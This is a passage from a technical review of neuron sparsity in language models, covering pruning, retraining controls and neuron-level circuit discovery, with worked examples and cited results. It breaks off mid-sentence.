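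The share of neurons needed can fall while the number needed rises, because larger models have so many more neurons. The Gemma 3 figures imply about 37,000 neurons in the smallest model and 1.33 million in the largest, which is 36 times as many. The share needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, a factor of 0.57, so the number needed grows about 20-fold (36 × 0.57).

The share of neurons needed indicates how much computation a model could in principle skip. The number matters more for tracing how the model chose a word, and 286,000 neurons is far too many to examine one by one. The increases in the table aren't directly comparable between families, because the largest Gemma model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest Granite model has only four times as many as the smallest Granite model. In each family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number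 of parameters.

The number of neurons a model needs per token doesn't depend on its size alone. The Granite model with 2 billion parameters needs more than the OLMo model with 7 billion. When inneratom-ai compared two mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family, it found that the larger one needed more, mostly because it has more layers.

A fixed percentage also allows weaker models a larger absolute rise in loss. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.087 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. With a fixed absolute rise, the increase in Gemma 3 might therefore be less than 20-fold. The trend would be unlikely to reverse, since the share of neurons kept would have to shrink 36-fold to cancel out the growth in the total number of neurons.

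### Does the router make neurons look more selective?

A neuron is selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts are unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. For example, a neuron that responds to months, numbers and surnames will look like a specialist in months if the router sends its expert only months.

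To test this, the group used k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router to sort the same tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the trained router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first.

Goodfire tested neither of these two models. In the model it did test, the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the explanation may not apply. inneratom-ai leaves checking this to future work. The finding also concerns what neurons respond to, so it doesn't challenge the 2.9% figure. It is more relevant to the broader claim by Goodfire's Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons are understandable. A later section discusses that claim.

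### What a 2.9% rise in loss means

If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058. The probability it typically gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. This drop would be hard to notice if it were spread evenly over a text. But loss, like perplexity, averages over tokens, so the same rise could come from one token in a hundred becoming about 330 times less probable while the other 99 stay the same.

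Small differences in loss can also represent a lot of training. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) discusses sparse autoencoders, whose output researchers sometimes substitute for a model's own activations. Bushnaq estimates that the resulting rise in loss, though it looks modest, usually leaves the model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. If ten times as much training compute lowered a model's loss by 10%, Goodfire's 2.9% rise would cancel the benefit of nearly doubling the compute. The true relationship between compute and loss could be quite different, and the researcher Neel Nanda, replying to Bushnaq, notes that the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

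Loss is a particularly weak guide to reasoning. Researchers measure it on existing text, where the model always continues from the correct preceding words. When the model writes out its reasoning, it has to build on its own words, including any mistakes. Loss can therefore miss failures like those of Siam and colleagues' pruned maths models, which often reached the right answer and then repeated themselves without stopping.

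Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed weak activations in two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them trained to reason at length before answering. As they zeroed more activations, the reasoning version's performance on school mathematics fell slightly less than the other version's. On a test of general knowledge it fell faster than the other's, because the reasoning version's outputs grew longer and reached the length limit. So zeroing weak activations can change how a model reasons even when it retains the relevant knowledge.

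The effect also varies with the task, so a single percentage for a whole model averages over large differences. Szatkowski and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It could lose up to 83% of its activations and keep 99% of its accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it could lose at most 51% for the same result.

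Unusual inputs could be harder still. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the Goodfire paper's results were based on, and suggested testing gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. People most need to understand a model in these cases, and a low average loss on ordinary text is little evidence about them.

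The reply by inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to respond, but as of early December 2026 the company doesn't seem to have done so publicly. In another Goodfire paper from November, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the same small sets of neurons recur. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that work together on many prompts. On 10.3% of new prompts, one of these groups could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction. The search may have missed some groups, but the result gives no reason to think that the neurons active on each token usually form a small, fixed set.

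### Smaller sets, with some training

Much smaller sets of neurons don't seem to work on their own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) recommends keeping around 64 activations per layer for studying what neurons do. That is about 0.6% of the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, while Gemma 3 models needed 21.5% to 37.9% in the tests by inneratom-ai. When Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned Gemma 3 4B to its strongest activations without any training, its predictions diverged strongly from the original model's. The outputs of the pruned MLP blocks were further from the correct values than a constant average would have been.

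They then trained a correction, a single matrix that multiplies the pruned output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y$$

With this addition, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced its MLP blocks. Transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate those blocks using only a few active units at a time. The strongest neurons evidently carry much of the information needed to predict the next token, but the rest of the model can't use it properly until training has adjusted for what is missing.

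Some researchers build the restriction into training. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models that keep only the largest activations in most layers, leaving the last few layers dense. Training starts with all activations and gradually phases out the weaker ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also trains a model under such a limit, to make its neurons easier to interpret. These models learned to work with few active neurons, so their performance doesn't show that the weak activations in an ordinary model have no effect.

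## Does retraining restore the old computation or build a new one?

Retraining raised the score of Baan and colleagues' pruned networks from 12.4% to 92.5%. This recovery has two possible explanations, and the final score doesn't distinguish between them. The kept neurons may have held the mechanism for the task all along, so that retraining only had to repair the connections that pruning cut. Or they may have been spare capacity that the network used to learn the task again.

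### Telling survival from relearning

Researchers can use control experiments to tell whether the original mechanism survived pruning or the network relearned the behaviour during retraining. One such control, which the 2019 experiment lacked, is to keep the same number of randomly chosen neurons and retrain them in the same way. If the top-ranked neurons held the mechanism, they should recover the behaviour faster or more fully than the random ones.

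Researchers can also give the pruned network's architecture new random weights and train it from scratch. If this new network performs just as well as the pruned one, the weights kept from the original network weren't necessary for that performance.

The remaining control is to keep retraining too short for a fresh network to learn the task, so that any recovery must draw on something that survived the pruning. For the 2019 experiment, this would mean training a fresh network with 26 neurons in each part for 20 passes through the training data and measuring how well it performs.

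The length of retraining affects the other two controls as well. Given enough training, random neurons and fresh networks may catch up however far behind they started, so a tie after long retraining is weak evidence that nothing survived. After short retraining, the results are easier to interpret:

| Where the mechanism was | Top-ranked or random neurons? | Pruned or fresh network? |
|---|---|---|
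| Mostly in the top-ranked neurons | Top-ranked do better | Pruned does better |
| Spread across the whole network | About equal | Pruned does better |
| Nowhere in the surviving neurons | About equal | About equal |

A tie between top-ranked and random neurons, as in the middle row, can mean that many neurons each hold a little of the mechanism, so almost any selection preserves part of it. It can also mean that the ranking was poor and missed a small group that held the mechanism.

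These controls compare only scores, so they can show that something useful survived but not that the network still computes its answers in the same way. Showing that would require comparing internal activations, as Sun and Toneva do.

### The history, 2018 to 2020

The early controls used image classifiers, and most gave evidence against the idea that the kept parts were special. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed filters from VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with 69% accuracy. They pruned one layer at a time, retrained briefly after each, and finished with 12 passes through a tenth of the training images. The table shows the accuracy they reached with random selection and with three of their six scores for choosing filters. For the last column, the final retraining used all the training images.

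| How they chose the filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Average activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Connection strength, measured as the sum of a filter's absolute weights, was the only score that clearly beat random selection. Its lead at 50% shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6 when retraining used all the images. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, random selection did slightly better than connection strength in all six comparisons.

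The scores had little advantage before retraining either, except in the first four layers of VGG-16, where removing the weakest filters did less damage than removing random ones. So the tie after retraining may partly mean that the scores were bad at finding the important filters.

In one of Mittal and colleagues' experiments, a pruned network clearly learned something new during retraining, because it ended up more accurate than the original. They retrained pruned networks on only 52 of the 1,000 classes. The original network had classified 74% of the images from these classes correctly. A network that had lost a random quarter of its filters reached 85.9% after retraining.

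In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch in the shapes that pruning had produced. When the pruning had removed whole filters or larger parts, the fresh networks usually matched or beat the retrained ones. For example, one pruned version of ResNet-34 reached 72.56% accuracy after retraining. A fresh network of the same shape reached 72.77% when trained for as many passes through the data as the original network, and 73.03% when trained with as much computation as the original. Liu and colleagues concluded that the large network's "important" weights are typically not useful to the small one, and that pruning is mainly a way of finding a good shape.

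That conclusion holds for final accuracy but not for training time. The fresh networks trained for at least 90 passes through the photographs, while the pruned ones usually had 20, so the inherited weights may have held much that a fresh network needs far longer to learn. Even for final accuracy, weight pruning was an exception on this large set of photographs. ResNet-50 reached 76.09% after losing 60% of its convolutional weights, while the best fresh network with the same connections reached 74.91%.

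Liu and colleagues also tested the lottery-ticket hypothesis, which Hupkes suggested as an explanation for the 2019 result. They gave filter-pruned networks the starting weights that the surviving filters had in the original training. This made no difference to accuracy, with one version of VGG-16 reaching 93.62% with its original starting weights and 93.60% with new random ones.

Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, showed that the usual way of retraining had put pruned networks at a disadvantage. Training normally starts with large adjustments to the weights and ends with small ones, and the learning rate controls their size. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the last, smallest rate throughout. Renda and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. Suppose a network had 90 passes through its data, and they retrain it for 60 more:

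- Fine-tuning starts from the final weights and uses a learning rate of 0.0004 throughout.
- Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values after pass 30 and repeats the last 60 passes, with the learning rate starting at 0.04 and falling to 0.0004.
- Learning-rate rewinding repeats the same sequence of learning rates but starts from the final weights.

Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both beat fine-tuning in almost all the tests, and learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding. Larger learning rates may therefore explain part of the advantage that fresh networks had in earlier comparisons.

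Weight rewinding is useful for studying whether the old computation survives because it discards what the remaining weights learned late in training. After pruning filters, Renda and colleagues could rewind the remaining weights to the start of training without losing accuracy, and new random weights did about as well. When they pruned individual weights instead, rewinding to the start reduced accuracy, and new random weights did poorly. A filter-pruned network's good score after full-length retraining is therefore not evidence that it kept its old computation.

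### A task that takes too long to relearn

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied whether pruning could reduce a general network to a single skill. They used a task that networks learn slowly and allowed only a short period of retraining.

The task, called compositional multitask sparse parity, is to decide whether certain bits of the input contain an odd number of ones. The input has control bits and task bits. Each control bit stands for a subtask, and each subtask has its own positions among the task bits. When several control bits are on, the network has to count the ones in the positions of all the corresponding subtasks together.

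Suppose there are three subtasks, A, B and C, and the task bits are 101100010. If A covers the first three positions, B the next three and C the last three, the correct answers are:

| Control bits on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 2 | 0 (even) |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| C | 010 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| A, B and C | 101100010 | 4 | 0 (even) |

A network that can already do A, B and C separately can use those three answers to get the combined one. If they are 0, 1 and 1, the number of ones is even, so the combined answer is 0. A network trained only on the combined task has to find the right nine bits all at once, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of bits grows.

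Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a task that combines four subtasks of four bits each. When training also included the separate subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion.

For the pruning experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of three-bit subtasks. One family was A, B, C and their combination ABC, and the other was D, E, F and DEF. They then tried to keep ABC and remove DEF. They ranked neurons by how much switching each one off changed the loss on ABC, and deleted the lowest-ranked first.

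Accuracy on ABC fell quickly. But after 1,000 further training steps on ABC alone, about five million examples, the networks regained their accuracy even when pruned more heavily than they could tolerate without retraining. Michaud and colleagues argue that 1,000 steps are too few to learn the combined task from scratch, so the mechanism must have partly survived.

This is better evidence of survival than a recovered score alone, but the 40 failed networks had a harder task. They were learning to combine 16 bits, while the pruned ones had to combine only nine. Training a fresh network of the pruned size for the same 1,000 steps would show directly how much of the recovery could be relearning. The old computation may also have survived only in part. For example, the surviving neurons might still compute the answers to A, B and C, while retraining rebuilds the step that combines them.

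### Entangled skills and the group-lasso penalty

Michaud and colleagues cut networks to the smallest size from which ABC could still recover to 98%. A little training on DEF often brought back some of that skill too, which suggests that the remaining neurons were not all specific to ABC. Some neurons also had high importance scores for subtasks in both families.

The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, strongly affected how entangled the skills were. In some networks, the same procedure permanently removed DEF. Since the architecture and task were the same, whether a skill has its own neurons can be partly an accident of training, and a result from one network may not apply to networks trained from other seeds.

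The ranking may also have made the skills look more entangled than they were. Michaud and colleagues call their greedy pruning quite simple and say they can't rule out that a more sophisticated method would separate the skills better.

They managed to separate the skills by training the network further with a group-lasso penalty:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on ABC} + \lambda\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

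Each group $g$ contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron, plus its bias. The square root gives the length of the vector of these numbers, so a neuron whose only parameters are the weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is 0.001 here.

Under the group lasso, reducing the norm of a neuron's weights by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the neuron is strong or weak, so a neuron that doesn't help enough to offset its penalty can shrink to zero. A more common penalty, on squared weights, falls by less and less as a neuron shrinks, so weak neurons tend to remain.

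After 10,000 steps of this training, the networks had far fewer connections. Michaud and colleagues could prune them further without losing ABC, but couldn't recover DEF at any level of pruning.

The extra training produced at least some of the tidy structure, though. The penalty favoured moving the computation into fewer neurons, so the result doesn't show that the original network had a separate group for ABC. Even without the penalty, training on ABC alone for that long could make a network forget DEF. Repeating the training with $\lambda$ set to zero would show how much the penalty contributed.

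### Pruning, knowledge distillation and training from scratch

If inherited weights are useful, pruning a trained network should produce a good small network with less data than other methods need. Michaud and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They then made small networks for only the even digits in four ways: training from scratch, knowledge distillation with the large network as teacher, pruning with the group lasso, and pruning by a gradient-based importance score followed by retraining.

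The methods were compared by how many neurons and training examples each needed to reach 97% accuracy. Both kinds of pruning did better than distillation and training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, about 1% of the original number. Pruning heavily at the start, letting accuracy collapse and then retraining often worked best.

In distillation, the student also learns from the large network, but only from its outputs. The pruned network's advantage over the student suggests that the weights it kept were useful. A random selection of neurons might have had the same advantage, so the result doesn't show that the ranking found the right ones.

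Michaud and colleagues tentatively report a similar pattern in language models. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it to predict Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, this gave a lower loss than training a new model, whether or not the new model had a larger Llama model as its teacher.

None of these comparisons includes the large model's original training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) accounted for it in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion. They compared it with two models of the same shape trained from scratch, one on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and the other on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

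| Pruning method | What it removed | Fresh, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Fresh, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Neurons and residual dimensions | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Neurons and residual dimensions | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| FLAP | Neurons and attention heads | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
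| Wanda | Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Individual weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

(Residual dimensions are the entries of the running total to which each transformer block adds its output.)

With the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned model scored 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points higher than the fresh one in every comparison, so the inherited weights clearly helped. Fresh models trained on all 250 billion tokens overtook two of the pruned ones. Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that a fresh model can match pruning when the pruning removes large parts, but not when it removes individual weights. Their figures are less clear-cut, because the models pruned by FLAP and Sheared LLaMA also stayed slightly ahead. FLAP is the closest of these methods to plain neuron pruning, and it had the largest lead at 50 billion tokens.

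The advantage of inherited weights shrank as pruning removed more of the network. With about 81% of the parameters gone, the pruned models did no better than fresh ones on many of the tests. This suggests that little of the original computation survives very heavy pruning in a form that retraining can use. But the digit networks still benefited from inherited weights with only 1% of their neurons left, so where the benefit disappears must depend on the network and the task.

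### Random pruning in language models

In the Python experiment, Michaud and colleagues removed half of Llama-3.2-1B's neurons and a fifth of its residual dimensions, choosing them either by importance score or, as a control, at random. The model pruned by importance was better at first. After 5,365 steps of retraining, its loss had returned to the original model's level of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model's loss had reached 1.301.

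Pruned models beat fresh ones, and keeping random neurons worked as well as keeping the top-ranked ones, so the result fits the middle row of the first table. Michaud and colleagues likewise take it as a sign that the model has no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that they can identify with their score. This qualification matters for the residual dimensions, where the score correlated at only 0.05 with the measured effect of removal (on a logarithmic scale). For neurons the correlation was 0.80, so an advantage from keeping the top-ranked ones could reasonably have shown up.

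The pruned model regained the original loss, but it may not have regained everything the original could do. It had extra training on Python that the original lacked, and Michaud and colleagues tested both versions only on Python.

Other work also suggests that many different selections can work. *DRPruning* (2024) reports that separate pruning runs on Llama 2 models kept noticeably different parts, especially neurons, with no significant difference in perplexity. Asiaee's earlier result with randomly pruned image transformers suggests the same.

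Even brief retraining can make the choice of ranking unimportant. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) studied weight pruning followed by local reconstruction, which adjusts the surviving weights so that parts of the model reproduce their original outputs. The choice of score had a large effect without this step, but with it the differences between scores disappeared as models got larger, and keeping the largest weights sometimes matched a much more elaborate method. Because local reconstruction aims to reproduce the original model's internal outputs, it is closer to restoring the old computation than ordinary retraining is.

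Random selection can be hard to beat even without retraining. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, removed MLP neurons from language models and found that random pruning was a surprisingly strong baseline, particularly for smaller cuts. Their own method sorts neurons into random groups and uses activation size to decide which to remove. It performed about as well as gradient-based ranking and was up to 50 times faster.

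### What does a short recovery bring back?

A pruned language model can fail a test because it has lost the relevant ability, or because it no longer presents its answers properly. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, found that following instructions was the first thing to go. They removed neurons and attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B. At 30%, its score on a test of explicit instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, while its scores for knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. (Many of those tests are multiple choice, so a model that guesses would still get a fair share right.)

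They then retrained pruned models on about 1.5 million tokens per dataset, compared with 50 billion in *Small LLMs*. Training on general instructions helped more than training on school mathematics problems, even on the mathematics test. This suggests that some of the lost accuracy came from failing to respond in the expected form, and that the models still had the underlying ability. The effect was small, however. General instructions raised the overall average by 0.010 and mathematics problems by 0.005.

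Siam and colleagues saw much larger recoveries in their Qwen2.5 models. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the existing weights fixed and trains a small correction to each matrix, and made two passes through roughly 7,000 examples. These are the results for models that had lost 35% of their MLP neurons:

| Model | Intact | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
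| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7B | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

A model trained from scratch couldn't learn to write working programs from 7,000 examples, so most of the recovered performance must have depended on abilities that survived the pruning. Retraining also stopped many of the endless outputs described earlier, reducing their share from 99.7% to 22.8% in the larger maths model with 30% of its neurons removed.

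Even when old abilities survive, individual neurons may take on different roles. Salim and colleagues ranked the remaining neurons and heads by importance again after pruning. The new ranking's correlation with the old one was between 0.95 and 0.98 after a 10% cut but only 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50% cut. Units in the middle of the ranking moved most, while the most and least important tended to keep their places. This may help explain why Molchanov and colleagues got better results from pruning in small steps than from one large cut.

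### When the ranking still matters

The choice of neurons matters most when there is little or no retraining. Siam and colleagues' ranking beat random selection before any retraining. This is consistent with Michaud and colleagues' result, in which the ranked model also started ahead but tied with the random one after retraining.

*PALS* (2026) reports that gradient-based scores were worse than random for setting how much to prune from each layer of a language model. That experiment pruned individual weights and compared ways to divide the cuts between layers, so it doesn't show that gradients rank neurons badly within a layer.

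The choice of what to keep can matter more when most of a network is removed, because a random selection is more likely to miss something that the remaining parts can't replace. In Mittal and colleagues' 52-class experiment, selecting filters by connection strength beat random selection by 0.8 percentage points with 25% of the filters removed and by 3.7 points with 75% removed. But it had no such advantage in their ResNet-50 at any level of pruning.

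Ranking neurons by importance has an advantage on a narrow task only if the network uses relatively few neurons for that task and the score can find them. Salim and colleagues got their best results when they calculated importance on data that included the target task. But Mittal and colleagues designed a score to find the filters that mattered for their 52 classes, and after retraining it did worse than random selection at all three levels. Python was also a narrow task, and ranking lost its advantage there after retraining. In the parity networks, whether pruning could isolate a skill depended on the random seed.

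## How few neurons carry a single task, and are they the same ones each time?

A model that needs a large share of its neurons to predict ordinary text may need very few for one narrow task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons almost fully account for how it chooses between singular and plural verbs. Researchers call such a set of components, together with their interactions, a circuit.

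### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, judged their 26-head circuit for GPT-2's name task by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Arora and colleagues use the first two. Both start from a measure $m$, here the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences:

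$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the intact model. In $\varnothing$, every neuron is fixed at its average activation. In $C$, the circuit's neurons respond to the input and all others are fixed at their averages. In $\bar C$, only the circuit's neurons are fixed.

Suppose $m$ is 4.2 for the intact model, 0.2 with every neuron fixed, 3.8 with only the circuit responding and 0.6 with only the circuit fixed. Faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.90 and completeness is 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.10. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

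A circuit can do well on faithfulness but badly on completeness, where a lower score is better. If a model has two groups of neurons that can each do the whole job, either group alone has a faithfulness of 1. But holding one group fixed leaves the other working, so the first group's completeness is also 1, which shows that a circuit made of only that group is missing the second.

Faithfulness can fall below 0 if the circuit favours the wrong answer more than the baseline does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports −0.85 for one small circuit on a version of the name task. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the circuit matches the full model on every sentence, because $m$ is an average, and sentences on which the circuit overshoots can cancel out those on which it falls short. And since $m$ compares only two verb forms, a circuit could prefer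 "are" to "is" by the right margin while giving most of the probability to some other word.

### Scoring neurons for one task

The verb task comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The task pairs a sentence opening that has a singular subject with one that has a plural subject, such as "The parent" (which should continue with "is") and "The parents" ("are"). Some openings put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of the four sets of sentences, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others.

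The direct way to score a neuron is activation patching, which copies its activation from one sentence into the other and measures the change in $m$. As with the change in loss, gradients give a cheaper estimate. Integrated gradients computes one as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation on the original sentence, $v(x)$, and on its partner, $v(x')$. The difference is $\Delta v$.
2. Move the activation from $v(x')$ to $v(x)$ in $n$ equal steps. At each step, compute the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation.
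3. Average the gradients and multiply by $\Delta v$:

$$\text{score} = \Delta v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v\,=\,v(x')+\frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

4. Average the result over all the training pairs.

The steps matter when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 5, and $m$ rises by 1 per unit until the activation reaches 2.1, then stays flat. The true effect is 2.1, but a single gradient taken at 5 is zero, which would make the neuron look useless. With ten steps, the first four gradients are 1 and the other six are 0, so the score is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

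RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one gradient calculation per sentence. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from an older method for explaining a network's outputs. It works like this:

1. Run the model normally on the original sentence and its partner, and record $\Delta v$ for each neuron.
2. For the gradient calculation only, treat the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, with the values they had on the original sentence. These include the attention weights and the factor by which each layer rescales its input.
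3. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers together, halve the gradient that passes through the product.
4. Compute the gradient of $m$ in this simplified model, multiply it by $\Delta v$ and average over the pairs.

The Swish function in a gated neuron shows why the second step helps. Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 when its input is about −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient through the gate is zero. RelP instead treats Swish at that point as multiplication by a fixed 0.22, the ratio of output to input, so some of the signal passes back through the gate.

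The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, its activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second, a total of 12. Halving both brings the total back to 6.

Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, estimates from a single ordinary gradient correlated with the measured effects at 0.006, and estimates from RelP at 0.956. That test didn't cover single neurons, but Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with both RelP and integrated gradients, and RelP did better. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sets of sentences.

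### Why it matters where one measures

Earlier work had suggested that neuron circuits were much larger. Arora and colleagues attribute this to earlier comparisons using the entries of an MLP block's output, $W_2h$, as their units. Using the neurons' activations $h$, before the multiplication by $W_2$, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The same was true in two Gemma 2 models.

A single active neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds to nearly all 4,096 entries of the block's output. Keeping its contribution therefore takes one unit before the multiplication but could take thousands afterwards. Arora and colleagues suggest that the useful information lines up with single neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing similar singles out the individual entries of the output.

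With RelP, circuits made of neurons were about as small as equally faithful circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers use these features because they expect neurons to be a poor unit of analysis.

### The rest of the model still runs

This result doesn't mean that a network with only 200 neurons could choose the right verb, because all the attention heads still work normally and the other neurons are fixed at their average activation (mean ablation). If those averages come from the task's own sentences, as the paper's notation suggests, they can give later layers information that the sentences share, such as that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons then only have to supply what varies between sentences, which is whether the subject is singular or plural.

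The figure also counts a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters. In a circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 is counted three times, at the subject, at "near" and at the last noun. The number of distinct neurons is therefore somewhat lower than the size of the circuit.

The task needs attention to carry information from the subject to the verb's position. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one such route in Pythia-1B, a smaller model. Ten neurons at the subject process its grammatical number, one attention head moves the information, and eight neurons at the end of the sentence promote or oppose the matching verb form. According to the paper, this is not the complete mechanism, since another head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the information.

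These tests usually keep all of a chosen neuron's connections, which is a lenient standard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studied circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected. A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections among their top 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

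### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They asked the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions 50 such questions. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold of 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens.

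The researchers picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to. The 23 fell into six groups, four for the ideas "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas", and two for saying a capital and saying "Austin". The researchers then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

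Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") on most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate step and that particular neurons affect it. It is weaker evidence about how many neurons the step needs, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and chose a multiplier for each group. They also don't report that the 23 could produce the answer with the other 234 fixed.

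### Learning which neurons to keep

Ranking neurons one at a time can miss sets that work well together. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, search for a whole set at once. They attach an adjustable mask $m_i$, between 0 and 1, to every attention block, MLP block, attention head and neuron. Then they run the model on two inputs that call for different answers, such as a sentence about a war that started in 1950 and a corrupted copy in which it started in 1901. Each component passes on a mixture of its two activations:

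$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

If a neuron's activation is 5 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.25 makes it 2. A mask of 0 passes on only the misleading activation from the corrupted input, which is a harsher test than using the average activation.

The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}+\mathcal L_{\text{task}})+\lambda\sum_i \mathcal L_0(m_i)$$

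$\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}$ measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the original model's. $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is positive unless the right answer beats the wrong one by a set margin. The last term estimates how many components are still on, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them off. At the end, every mask becomes 0 or 1, and switching off a block switches off everything inside it.

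In GPT-2, which has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 attention heads, the circuits were as follows:

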